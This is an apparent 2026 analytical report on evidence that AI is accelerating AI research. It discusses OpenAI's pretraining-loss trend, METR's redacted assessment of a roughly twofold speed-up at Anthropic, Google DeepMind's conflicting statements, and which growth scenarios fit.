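In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell in the previous four years. A drop of that size means the model gives the correct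 token a probability about 12% higher, on a geometric average. Standard scaling laws would suggest a gradual slowdown if compute grew at a steady rate, so something else must have changed.

The sevenfold figure exaggerates how much faster AI as a whole was advancing in 2026, because loss showed so little of the progress of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During those years, reasoning models arrived and AI improved greatly in mathematics and programming. Loss didn't reflect these gains because it leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve in December.

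Broader measures did not show the same break. METR offered a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under this hypothesis, models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts text much better may not gain as much when it writes out long reasoning.

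The steep fall may also have a cause other than AI research automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep fall came from a backlog of improvements arriving together, and the rate should drop again once OpenAI has used up its stored ideas and spare compute. The timing fits this explanation, but gw did not claim to have shown that it is correct.

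The measurement could be misleading too. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the record does not correct for this, it may hide some earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. That change came nearly two years before the break, so it can't explain the steep fall.

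Even with these doubts, the record weakens one argument that progress might stall. Bengio and colleagues cited the disappointing GPT-4.5 as a sign that larger models might not be worth their cost. OpenAI later commercially released models that improved well beyond GPT-4.5 on pre-training alone.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop since February 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

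METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate METR could publish in most detail comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either the index understates Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean that part of the speed-up is not real, or Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

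Sustained acceleration is the better explanation only if unreleased internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, conceded that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The International AI Safety Report draws mostly on published research, so it would have had difficulty detecting sustained acceleration.

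Outsiders still cannot check most of the case. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove what it said was confidential information that could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, in part, to accept the published conclusions.

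METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that guess implies it would have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

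### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Training compute also contributes to progress, and AI did not make it grow faster, so all of the speed-up has to come from better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated without having seen the redacted evidence that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

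The growth rates in the February edition give a similar answer. Effective compute normally grows about 15-fold a year, so doubling the pace means 225-fold growth a year. If training compute still grew only fivefold, algorithmic progress would have to account for the remaining 45-fold. That is about 3.5 years of normal algorithmic progress, and squaring 3.5 gives a labour speed-up of about 12.

Anthropic's employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. This is strikingly close to the calculated figure, but the agreement proves little because small changes in the assumptions would change that figure considerably. Self-reports are also weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of model use in May, it objected to the sample size and wording and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The programmers in Becker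 and colleagues' trial had also misjudged their own speed.

The quantity of code is easier to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. If code now takes little effort to write, developers may write programs they would not have bothered with before, which add less to progress than the code they used to write.

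Anthropic's public statements were cautious. In an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.

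### Google DeepMind's conflicting accounts

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

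A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, an executive at the company, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements can both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need growing help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without having accelerated them. The situation may also have changed between October and November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October finding deserves more weight because it refers to a measured trend.

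The difference between the two companies is harder to explain. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or its index may overstate how good its recent models are. Each company measured itself with its own tools, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Google DeepMind's result shows that having AI write most of the code does not by itself produce a visible speed-up. This supports the February edition's caution about drawing conclusions about pace from the fact that AI is "routinely integrated".

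### Which scenario fits

AI progress had not stalled by the end of 2026. On tasks with checkable answers, time horizons grew faster than their long-run trend, which is evidence against a slowdown and favours acceleration over continued progress at the old rate. The evidence for acceleration is weaker on work that requires judgement. The two faster scenarios for 2030 depend on such work. For example, AI systems that match people at cognitive tasks would need to be able to design a useful evaluation.

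Whether the acceleration will last depends partly on its cause. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, responded to METR's assessment with a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has doubled its pace twice. Anthropic may therefore have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning training a year later, with AI assistance contributing little. Epoch AI's data support the first half of this argument. Three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not.

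METR partly agrees. It thinks non-AI factors contributed to the speed-up of late 2025, but it disagrees about the cause of the current pace, and its reasons are redacted. A one-off benefit would leave Anthropic progressing faster than before but at a constant rate, which is closer to continued progress than to the acceleration scenario. More data from 2027 could distinguish the two scenarios.

Even if AI caused most of the speed-up, the feedback loop might not be strong enough to sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

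The forecast of a tripling in the pace before 2029, which Bengio and colleagues cited in February, also remains unresolved. It concerns growth in effective compute, whereas METR's published estimate of a doubling at one company uses a benchmark index. Still, the doubling was more than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The forecasters in the pilot study answered before anyone outside Anthropic had seen these data.
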